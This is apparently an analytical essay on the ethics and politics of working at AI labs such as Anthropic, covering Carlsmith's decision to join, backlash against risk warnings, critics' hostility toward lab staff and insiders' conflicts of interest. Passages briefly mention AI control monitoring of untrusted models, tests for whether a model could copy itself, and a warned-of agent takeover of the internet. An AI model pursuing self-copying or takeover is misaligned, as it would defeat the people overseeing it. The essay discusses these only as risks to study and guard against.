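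Some people would object that accepting the job is unfair. Lyons compared people who don't do their part in a collective task to men who stand by while the rest push a car uphill. Glover finds this convincing for the car, because the others have to push harder, but not for an election, because one person staying at home doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, replies that people who care about fairness think it wrong to be unfair even when it places no burden on others. Refusing a lab job in order to leave the lab short of staff is more like pushing the car than voting, because each person who accepts makes the others' refusal less effective.

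### Anthropic with and without its staff

Carlsmith prefers today's AI industry to one without Anthropic, but he adds in a footnote that the comparison requires imagining what all the company's current staff would be doing instead.

Any comparison of the world with and without Anthropic depends heavily on where its staff would otherwise work. If they all worked for OpenAI, there would be one fewer competitor, but the remaining leader would be stronger and perhaps more careful. If they had spread out among governments, universities and non-profits, the labs would have fewer good engineers, and the public would have many more people able to check the labs' claims. Ignoring what the staff would do elsewhere makes Anthropic look better than it is, because it treats all their good work as lost. Carlsmith gives the concentration of talent at Anthropic as a reason why the comparison might mislead.

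His case for Anthropic also depends on what it does in the future, such as whether it moves heavily into automated alignment research at the right time. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things if they would cripple its business. Its training delay in November 2026 is some evidence that it will accept a smaller setback.

One commenter complained that Carlsmith "completely ignores an obvious option", which is to work against Anthropic. The commenter thought Carlsmith could achieve a lot as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator for an international treaty restraining the company and its rivals. The word "completely" is unfair, because Carlsmith discusses the view that people can best promote restraint from outside, and replies that a lab can promote it too, by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he doesn't compare what he personally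 could do at Anthropic with what he could do as a campaigner, and says he won't explain his thinking about his other options.

The commenter's complaint also applies to Williams's example of George. Williams admitted that philosophical examples arbitrarily restrict the available choices, and that his first case was especially open to this objection. George can only accept or refuse the job, but a well-known writer on AI risk has many other ways to spend the next few years. An argument that compares him only with his replacement leaves those out.

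### Where a safety researcher differs from George

George's job is to develop weapons, so he could do good there only by doing the job badly and hiding this from his employer. A safety researcher is openly employed to make a dangerous product less dangerous, so Glover's worry about years of pretence mostly doesn't apply. The job also doesn't have to conflict with the researcher's convictions. Someone committed to preventing an AI catastrophe may see the job as the best way to help prevent one.

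Carlsmith believes that no private company should be able to impose a risk of extinction on everyone alive, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or contributing to extinction. He writes that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly. He can still hold that his own work there reduces the risk.

The comparison would be closer if George were offered a job preventing leaks. His work could save the lives of laboratory staff and people living nearby, but it could also let the laboratory handle deadlier germs, reassure the neighbours and win a larger budget. Critics such as Remmelt Ellen say that AI safety research similarly helps labs sell their models and appear responsible. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about safety work that speeds up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

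He takes the worry about appearances more seriously. By joining Anthropic, he might lead people to trust it more than they should, and he wrote his announcement partly to explain how far his approval goes. He thinks Anthropic's attitude to safety is better than some competitors', so part of the signal he sends by joining is accurate. But the announcement is long, with 25 footnotes, and many more people will hear that a prominent person worried about AI has joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

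Anthropic's record partly supports both sides of the argument over whether safety work makes dangerous products possible. When its safety staff got the jailbreak classifiers to work, they met a condition of the old Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a reason to hold models back. But the company later rewrote the policy when it couldn't meet a harder condition. If the staff had refused to build the classifiers, the company might have rewritten the policy then and released its models with weaker protection.

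Refusing to do safety work can therefore stop a release only if the lab must meet safety requirements before release. Refusal would be more powerful if those requirements were set by a law, which the lab couldn't rewrite. Such a law would also make Ellen's charge more accurate, because the lab would need its safety researchers to sell anything, although what it sold would have to be safer.

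## The objection that harsh criticism damages the credibility of AI safety

Only legislators can pass a law that the labs can't rewrite, and Dario Amodei believes that some of the people warning about AI have made legislators less willing to act. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the "least sensible voices" became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He thought they put people off by sounding like preachers or science-fiction writers, and that they demanded drastic measures the evidence didn't support. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that the issue became culturally polarized, which led to gridlock. By 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although he thought real danger was considerably closer than it had been in 2023.

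Amodei objects to "doomerism", by which he means thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He considers optimists' prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful. He says Anthropic argued for a cautious, evidence-based approach when AI risk was a popular subject and kept doing so when it became unpopular.

Joe Carlsmith makes a narrower point about labs rather than their critics. In a footnote to his announcement that he was joining Anthropic, he explained why he might not want the company to be as vocal as he would be himself. He wrote that its views on misalignment are unusually credible because it leads the industry, so it should use its "crying danger" points wisely. But he also lists "freaking out at the right time and in the right way" among the useful things a lab can do, and a lab gets no benefit from its points if it never uses them.

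Harsh or alarming criticism could damage the cause in at least three ways, and each predicts something different:

- False alarms: people hear repeated warnings, see no disaster, and stop believing those who warn. Public concern, or trust in the warners, should fall as quiet years pass.
- Extreme demands: a call to ban superintelligence makes a modest bill look like a step towards a ban. People who have heard the extreme demand should support moderate groups less.
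- Ammunition: opponents of all regulation use the harshest attacks on the labs to discredit everyone who wants rules. Policy could then get worse even if public opinion stays the same.

### False alarms

The higher the risk a warner predicted, the more a year without a catastrophe should lower trust in the warner. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a warner is right, and that otherwise there is no danger. If the warner put the risk of catastrophe at 2% a year, three years without one should lower the listener's confidence only from 50% to 48.5%, because three such years were 94% likely even if the warner was right. If the warner put the risk at 50% a year, the listener's confidence should fall to 11%.

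In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of several labs, including Amodei and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date or probability, so three years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against it. But Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people acted as if surviving so far meant the danger was overblown, as people have done with nuclear war. If he's right, even very polite warnings would have become somewhat less persuasive.

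American polls do not show the decline in concern that we would expect if false alarms had damaged credibility. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. ChatGPT became popular over the same period, so the warnings may have contributed little to the rise. But concern hardly fell during the backlash Amodei describes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier surveys, also finds that Americans are consistently more concerned than excited, though many say they are equally concerned and excited when given that option.

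These polls measure concern about AI in general. Someone can worry about losing a job to AI and still dismiss people who predict extinction, so trust in those people might have fallen without changing the poll results.

There is also little sign that ordinary people's views on regulation have split along political lines. In an analysis with 14,239 observations, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that how risky people think AI is predicts their views on regulation much better than whether they are on the left or the right. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which examines attitudes to EU rules, finds that people consider whether current rules go far enough and don't simply follow partisan cues. The 2025 paper partly supports Amodei, however, because attitudes seemed more tied to ideology and emotion among people who see AI as a risk than among those who see it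 as an opportunity.

Amodei says in a footnote that ordinary people seem very concerned about AI compared with policymakers, though he considers some of their worries, such as AI's water use, misguided. The gridlock he describes is therefore mostly among politicians. If harsh critics caused it, they did so without making the public less worried.

### Extreme demands and moderate groups

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for how a movement's extreme members affect support for its moderates. The effect could be negative, if people judge the moderates guilty by association, or positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested both possibilities, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate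 change with 1,656.

Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the second group.

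| The first group's aims and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments, a small effect. Radical aims made no reliable difference. The results did not depend on participants' political party, and radical tactics did not lower support for climate policies in general.

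A peaceful march for a treaty banning superintelligence combines radical aims with moderate tactics. In both experiments, the moderate group had slightly more support when the first group used that combination than when both groups were moderate, though the difference could be due to chance. This evidence doesn't suggest that pause campaigners make people less willing to support a modest transparency law, but the campaigners may reduce support for themselves. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical.

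Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast between them more likely. Nobody in the experiments tried to convince participants that the groups were the same. If a movement's opponents convinced people of this, the researchers would expect the benefit to shrink and perhaps turn into harm. In AI politics, opponents often try to do this by using "doomer" both for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, and for people who want companies to publish their safety tests.

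The researchers also suggest that moderates may gain more if they publicly separate themselves from radicals. Amodei could therefore be helping his own proposals by distancing himself from doomers. But he doesn't say who the doomers are. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the AI industry portrays its critics as "crazy weirdos" without making clear which critics it means. Readers who don't know whom Amodei is criticizing may apply his criticism to everyone who worries about extinction, including people who want the same laws he does.

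### What frightening messages do

If talk of extinction makes people dismiss the whole subject, it should also make them care less about AI's more ordinary harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, during the period Amodei describes. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening lines of its article. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

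The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result.

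Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Their experiments therefore show how people react to reading about extinction in sober prose, which is roughly how Amodei wants people to discuss it, but not how they react to the same claim written like a sermon or an insult.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect such a distant danger to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, and support this with a message test on 1,063 people. This suggests that some warnings about extinction are ineffective, which is different from causing a backlash.

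A campaign can talk about both ordinary harms and catastrophe. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with every group. The argument began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then turned to the attack on Hugging Face, and only after that to catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, but this is some evidence that a campaign can mention catastrophe without dividing people by ideology.

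Blunt warnings can persuade too, at least when people have chosen to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The survey had no control group, so the talk, the discussion or a wish to please the organisers could explain the changes. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article, which suggests that even a short explanation can have an effect.

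None of these studies varied the harshness of a warning while keeping its content the same. None compared a warning from a lab employee with the same warning from a protester, and none reports testing its messages on legislators, the people Amodei says the backlash affected. A direct test would give congressional staff calm and angry versions of the same argument, attribute each to an insider or an outsider, and then ask their views on a modest bill.

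### Other causes of the backlash

Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the backlash false and says that it "clearly" uses "doomerism" "as a slur". He thinks the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, whose own language was far more sensational. He gives the example of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He also finds it odd that Amodei objects to science fiction in an essay that opens with a scene from the film *Contact*.

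Mowshowitz concedes that people worried about AI have made mistakes. He thought at the time that the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause was a mistake, and he thought some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. But he says every important cause has had people who went too far, and that most of those worried about AI have been extraordinarily restrained. Too much restraint is also a problem, because at some point nobody hears the warning. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could say that AI might take over, and Mowshowitz thinks this makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen.

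Amodei is right that some people found the language off-putting. *Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023 a *Nature* editorial complained of "fearmongering narratives", and that the Washington Post quoted critics who said claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". But *Nature* wanted action on AI's present risks, so it wasn't leading a backlash against regulation. Its editorial also appeared about a month after Amodei and other lab leaders had signed their restrained, one-sentence statement about extinction. People who find the idea of extinction from AI absurd may call it religious however calmly someone states it.

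The change in Washington has a simpler, political explanation. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled America's best, which gave opponents of regulation another argument. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. All of this could have happened without anyone overstating the danger, though people who did overstate it may have made the issue easier to ridicule.

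Near the end of the same essay, Amodei also points to money as a cause. He writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes even the simplest safety measures hard to adopt. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected Anthropic's proposals for export controls and modest regulation, which he considers common sense. Anthropic made these proposals in the sober manner he recommends. If even sober proposals fail because so much money is at stake, the harsh critics may have made little difference.

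Despite the gridlock, California and New York both passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, after the mood in Washington had changed. Amodei praises the "few brave people" responsible. If harsh critics had put politicians off the subject, those bills should have been very hard to pass.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who had allegedly then gone to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to smash its doors with a chair. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that, according to the FBI, he was carrying a document that discussed killing Altman and the risk of AI to humanity. His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis. By July his case had not gone to trial, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail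 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge had set a date for a preliminary hearing.

Some of the labs' defenders blamed the critics. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that spreading some of their ideas has consequences. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who accepts that Holly Elmore has never advocated violence but thinks apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious followers. Weiss-Blatt also points to November 2025, when OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place after callers reported that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices.

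PauseAI condemned the April attack. It said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation and that none of the 34 messages he had posted on its public chat server over two years explicitly called for violence. Elmore told Goldman she heard the news on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the peaceful groups breeds resentment and can push a few people towards violence.

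Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* counters that AI executives have talked in existential terms for a decade. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Insiders also disagreed about the attack. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all AI critics together as doomers, though he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

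One attack can't show how much anyone's language contributed to it. Frightening warnings may well attract unstable people, and a true warning can do this as easily as a false one. Critics can reduce the danger by changing how they talk about people, without playing down what they think AI might do. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz asks them to stop calling lab staff "murderers" or "evil" and to stop saying that the labs brought violence on themselves, even if they believe it. He still says that AI will probably kill everyone.

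Krishnan's response is the clearest example of opponents using extreme behaviour against a movement, since he held a whole community responsible for one man's alleged crime. It is less clear that this worked. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticized its radical fringe. His view fits the experiments on radical flanks, but neither he nor Krishnan offered data on how the attack affected support for regulation.

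### When lab leaders raised the alarm

Amodei's theory implies that politicians should listen more readily to a sober expert with concrete evidence. Amodei fit that description when he called for the industry to slow down in September 2026. He clearly understood the technology and could cite the attack on Hugging Face, but within three days President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

Amodei could answer that the polarization of 2023 and 2024 had outlasted the people who caused it. That may be true, but then the theory fits either outcome, because he could credit a sober warning's success to its sobriety and blame its failure on damage the doomers had already done. To make the theory testable, he would have to say how long he expects the damage to last, or compare AI with a similar issue that had no harsh campaigners.

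Many who rejected his call attacked his motives. China's Global Times accused him of trying to hold back Chinese AI, and The American Conservative accused him of building a cartel. Outside critics who call a lab's safety work a sales pitch may encourage this kind of suspicion, which could help opponents of regulation that the critics themselves want. But a state newspaper and a magazine worried about big business hardly needed outside critics to make them suspicious.

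Politicians still took two small steps within weeks, the White House accord and the agreement to hold talks with Beijing. The protests continued throughout, so harsh critics did not prevent these steps. The Hugging Face attack may have done more to bring them about than anyone's choice of words.

Amodei has also put some of Anthropic's credibility at risk. In September he warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, whereas the statement he signed in 2023 had no deadline. If no such takeover happens by September 2027, opponents of regulation can call the warning a false alarm. They may do so even if the labs prevent a takeover by following his advice, because people rarely credit a warning for a disaster that didn't happen.

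## The objection that hostility drives lab staff out of the discussion

Zac Hatfield-Dodds answers harsh criticism directed at lab staff, but in his reply to *Asks for Anthropic* he guessed that most of his colleagues don't because it is "absolutely exhausting". He said that readers treat employees as liars for misremembering something or being misinterpreted. Readers take remarks out of context anyway, he said, and the employee probably can't correct them. He also said that a loud minority makes the AI safety community by far the most hostile and least charitable environment he spends any time in.

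He must have written this between about June and October 2024. Stein-Perlman's list, which he was answering, mentions Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, and refers to the RSP revision that Anthropic published in October as still to come. His complaint therefore predates Samin's post and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, both of which gave critics more to be angry about.

Stein-Perlman himself had been polite and sent Hatfield-Dodds nearly the whole list two weeks before publishing it. One item was that labs should encourage employees to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they revealed no secrets and spoke only for themselves. Hatfield-Dodds said he already felt free to do this and often did, with friends and family, at public events and sometimes online.

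Even critics who feel no sympathy for lab employees have a reason to care, because when an employee gives up on public debate, outsiders lose corrections they may not get from anyone else. The employees who stay may be the ones who best tolerate hostility rather than the ones with the most to say. A few hostile people can be enough to drive employees out. If one reply in twenty is hostile, a post with 40 replies has an 87% chance of getting at least one hostile reply.

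It is hard to know how many employees have gone quiet. In *evhub's Shortform*, Evan Hubinger asked outsiders what Anthropic should do differently. His team's job included finding the company's mistakes on safety, and he wanted to hear almost any idea that was new to him. Employees have also spoken as a group in the July 2026 letter, whose signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026), though signing a letter is much less tiring than spending a week answering questions about it.

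Insiders also avoid some arguments for reasons unrelated to hostility. Speaking to a friendly interviewer, Shah declined to debate Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe because, he said, whenever he argues against one part of it, another part turns out to mean something else.

### Why answering critics is stressful

In a comment under Stein-Perlman's list, the critic Adam Scholl guessed that Hatfield-Dodds found public debate stressful mostly because Anthropic's plan makes little sense and is hard to defend. As Scholl understood it, the company was trying to build a mind vastly smarter than any human and relied on "periodic vibe checks" of its staff for safety. One reply called his explanation more of an insult than a well-considered psychological model. Ray Arnold, a site moderator, thought Scholl's summary was unfair but contained a little truth.

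Scholl conceded that summing up the RSP in one sentence had probably been unnecessarily rude, and explained his reasons more fully. He wrote that nobody understands the models well enough to check directly for the most worrying properties, so testers look for abilities that might come first. For example, they might test whether a model can search files for passwords, as a partial sign that it could copy itself without help. He added that people at the company then decide how worried to be, under a policy with so many caveats that it barely constrains them.

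An Anthropic employee told that the whole plan is a vibe check can do little except deny it. Scholl's longer version makes the same criticism, but the employee could respond by showing that the password test predicts the dangerous ability well, or by pointing to a threshold that leaves little room for judgement.

Ben Pace, another critic in the thread, praised Hatfield-Dodds for taking part and blamed Anthropic's leaders for making it so hard. Employees had told him they wanted to explain how the RSP might change, but confidentiality prevented them. He suspected the leaders had made the confidentiality rules strict partly to discourage public debate. An Anthropic employee answered that everyone involved in setting the rules saw the difficulty of taking part as a drawback. The employee thought confidentiality by default was the only workable policy, because one person's misjudgement can reveal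 a secret and people can infer one fact from another.

Pace also argued that having a weak case adds to the stress. Someone accused of stealing money has a worse time if they did steal it, partly because an innocent person can show the books. But confidentiality may prevent an innocent employee from showing them. Another commenter went further, treating the difficulty of discussing Anthropic's work without making the company look bad as strong evidence that it behaves badly. This inference is weak, because strict secrecy would make the discussion difficult even if the company behaved well.

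Pace proposed that Anthropic create teams to find out what is happening inside the company and answer critics in comment sections and interviews. Some research teams would also spend between a tenth and half of their year preparing work and decisions for publication. That would be expensive, but researchers would no longer have to defend the company in their spare time. It is also more practical than expecting everyone on a public forum to be polite.

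### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

One reader asked Hatfield-Dodds for real cases of people treating Anthropic employees as liars over something misremembered or misinterpreted. Another commenter suggested the dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. This commenter said that Anthropic had never made that promise and that outsiders had misread its communications, but wasn't sure anyone had called the staff liars.

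Others replied that the early investor Dustin Moskovitz and the pseudonymous writer Gwern both say they heard it from Dario Amodei in private. Gwern is known for the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that AI systems become more capable mainly by getting bigger.

Misread public statements can't explain what these two people say they heard in private. One of them might have misremembered, but both are less likely to have misremembered in the same way. They could still have mistaken a plan for a promise, and people who accept both reports disagree about whether Amodei made a commitment.

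Carlsmith discusses the dispute in a footnote to his announcement that he was joining Anthropic. He thinks that if the company made a commitment not to push the frontier and broke it, that was bad and a reason to expect less of its other safety promises. But he believes it took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine. He calls the reluctance "defeasible", meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. In his view, benefiting from a sincere reluctance and later abandoning it is different from breaking a promise.

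If Amodei said, "We will not push the frontier," investors could rely on it, and Anthropic would owe them an explanation if it changed course. If he said, "We would rather not push the frontier," he only described a preference, which could change as competition grew. Still, if he knew that investors or recruits had taken it as a promise, he should have corrected them. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the company gained credibility from the impression it gave. His distinction between a commitment and a preference doesn't settle whether Anthropic did enough to correct it.

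Critics can fairly say that at least two people got the same understanding from Amodei and that some of Anthropic's public statements suggested the same thing, so defenders can't dismiss the whole story as a misreading by outsiders. It isn't yet established that he broke a promise, although one critic in the thread wrote of "silent reneging on the commitment" as if it were. Defenders can fairly say that Anthropic held back for a time and gave something up by doing so. One commenter on Samin's post thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, but also that its leaders were either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

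In *Asks for Anthropic*, Stein-Perlman had asked the company to confirm that the RSP had replaced an older policy against public launches that meaningfully advanced the frontier. A one-sentence answer from Anthropic would have cleared up part of this. Hatfield-Dodds didn't address the request in his public reply, which wasn't meant to cover every item. An employee has good reason to resent being called a liar over a private conversation he wasn't part of, but his employer could have made the accusation less likely by stating its policy.

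### Shah's advice to treat a company as apathetic

People who worry about AI often see themselves as adversaries of the labs. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shah said they would do better to think of a lab as apathetic. A company that can make only a few safety changes at a time looks apathetic to an outsider with a proposal, though Shah doesn't think Google DeepMind actually is. The outsider therefore has to specify exactly what the lab should do and show why the change won't damage anything else the lab needs.

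Shah had specific advice for researchers who want a lab to use their work soon:

- Ask someone at the company whether the project would be useful before starting it. Shah gets too many emails to answer most of them himself, but thinks most of the people who report to him would be fairly excited to talk.
- Bring a solution or a way of measuring the problem. A lab is unlikely to use a paper that only explains a problem, unless the problem is one it cares about a great deal.
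- Report how much computing power the solution needs and how much delay it adds, as well as whether it works.
- Try hard with the simplest method first. Academic journals reward novelty, so researchers have little reason to make the ordinary method work well before comparing their own with it.

Redwood Research's work on control shows how this can succeed. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its AI systems, so Redwood didn't have to persuade it to do so. Redwood contributed a distinction between models a company can trust and models it can't, and a way to compare safeguards by how safe and useful they are. Shah said this had influenced his thinking quite a lot.

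The advice works when a lab has no strong objection to a change but hasn't made it yet. A critic can check this by asking whether the lab would still refuse if the change took no time or money. When Stein-Perlman wrote his list, Anthropic had gone more than a year without setting up a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report faults, even though it had committed to one. He later marked that item as done. The delay looks like the kind Shah describes, but there is no evidence that the list ended it.

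Apathy is a poor explanation when a company works to oppose something. In 2024, for example, Anthropic lobbied to remove a part of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. A better-designed proposal won't help if the company dislikes what it would achieve. Stein-Perlman recognized this, writing that his request for better policy advocacy might come from a real disagreement and so be intractable.

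Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, commented online about the company's secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith thought the comment was misleading, and McCandlish later clarified it. Anthropic has stopped using the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones. Pace claims that the company's leaders almost never engage with public criticism unless they face a major embarrassment. This episode fits his claim, but one case can't show what the leaders would have done without the publicity.

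### What campaigns against other companies suggest

Carlsmith encountered a more confrontational approach as a trial employee at Open Philanthropy, where he studied the effect of its early grants for campaigns to make companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. The apparent scale of the results astonished him. Such campaigns typically ask a company for one definite change by a certain date, which is as specific as Shah would like, but they also publicly shame the company if it refuses. Carlsmith gives no figures in his announcement, and he was assessing his own employer's grants, so his reaction is only weak evidence that the method works.

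In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of companies between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation was already declining. In *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (2016), Charles Eesley, Katherine DeCelles and Michael Lenox compared the tactics that different activists use against companies. They found that protests and boycotts brought media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes brought little but could make investors see the company as riskier.

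Neither study tested quiet technical advice of Shah's kind, so they can't show whether it works better than pressure. They do suggest that public pressure works best on a company with a reputation to lose. Anthropic is such a company, since it attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for safety.

In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, one group's radical tactics slightly raised support for a moderate group, which suggests that a movement can use both approaches. But the participants were members of the public, and a lab manager who has just been insulted by one critic may be less willing to talk to that critic's polite allies.

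Unlike campaigners against caged hens, who rarely need a supermarket's employees to explain egg production, AI critics also want lab researchers to share what they know, and some want them to put pressure on their own leaders. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin told Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and think for themselves, then asked whether the company's actions make sense if it is pursuing the goals they think it is. The question is a good one, but an employee who has already thought about it for years may stop reading when told to think for themselves.

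### Whether discomfort matters beside the risk

Many critics think an employee's discomfort is trivial compared with the danger. One replied to Hatfield-Dodds that Anthropic is making decisions on behalf of everyone, so it owes humanity a much clearer account of what it would do if a test showed a model was dangerous. Pace argued that people who hold great power over others without their consent have to show up and answer questions. Another critic granted that Anthropic is better than OpenAI but objected to using OpenAI as the standard, and said people should be able to ask a company not to build machines that might kill everyone.

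The critics are right that even a small chance of a company killing everyone matters far more than an employee's unpleasant evening online. But Hatfield-Dodds wasn't asking anyone to accept more danger to spare his feelings. To justify hostility, a critic has to show that it reduces the danger, however great that danger is.

Some critics argue that politeness has already failed. A long-time MIRI employee wrote that years of milder conversations with Anthropic and Open Philanthropy seemed to have produced no serious change of course, so he had described their views in deliberately unflattering terms, hoping to wake some people up. The post got attention, but he later called it sloppy, said this might have been the wrong approach, and apologized to anyone who had taken his descriptions for what the two organisations would say about themselves.

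Stein-Perlman's experience gives some support to this impatience, since he marked only one of his nearly twenty requests as done, and Anthropic had already promised that one. The harsher comments beneath his list didn't visibly achieve more. They led to a long argument about whether Anthropic had a real plan, in which Stein-Perlman ended up defending the company. He thought Anthropic building powerful AI was probably better than the likely alternative. He eventually wrote that the replies tended to make him sad and distracted, said this was his own fault, and asked people to stop commenting.

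## How far insiders' interests weaken their testimony

Hatfield-Dodds was asking readers to trust him when he said that private information pointed away from Samin's conclusions. Shah does the same when he describes how little room Google DeepMind has for extra safety work. Critics answer that labs pay these people and that a salary can shape what a person believes.

A conflict of interest exists when something a person could gain or lose creates a significant risk of distorting how they carry out a duty. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* uses this definition for the experts who advise doctors. The definition requires only a risk of distortion, so an insider can have a conflict of interest and still be right. Four things could distort what insiders say: their pay and shares, the selection of people who take lab jobs, daily contact with colleagues who agree, and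 limits on what employees may say in public.

### Pay and shares

Shares make up a large part of an Anthropic employee's pay, so someone who persuades the company to delay a model may lose money. One reader asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting shares when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said it was worst for the company's leaders, who own the most and have the most influence. He decided to take the shares for now and give them up if he later thought he should. He wanted money to donate, but also for security, his family and perhaps children. He added that refusing shares would not solve the whole problem, because someone with a cash salary may also keep quiet to protect it.

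An Anthropic employee in the same discussion doubted that their shares affected their decisions much, since they could not remember thinking about the shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that readers were entitled to disbelieve them, and named pressures they considered much stronger, including their social circle, a stable high-status job and the fear of hurting people's feelings.

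Giving shares away reduces the conflict of interest less than it seems to. A second employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, said Anthropic matched gifts from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half their shares. Suppose such an employee has shares worth $2 million and pledges half. With the match, charities would receive $4 million. If the share price halves and the match falls with it, the employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. Someone who cares about those charities may be more reluctant to recommend a costly delay than someone who plans to keep all their shares.

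### Who joins and whom they talk to

Lab staff would tend to approve of their employer even if nobody were paid. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers, half of whom think a lab does more good than harm. If 80% of that half would accept a job there, and 10% of the others would, the lab can recruit 450 people, of whom 400 approve of it. Approval is 89% inside the lab and 50% in the field, though nobody has lied or changed their mind. The gap widens if employees who stop approving of the lab resign.

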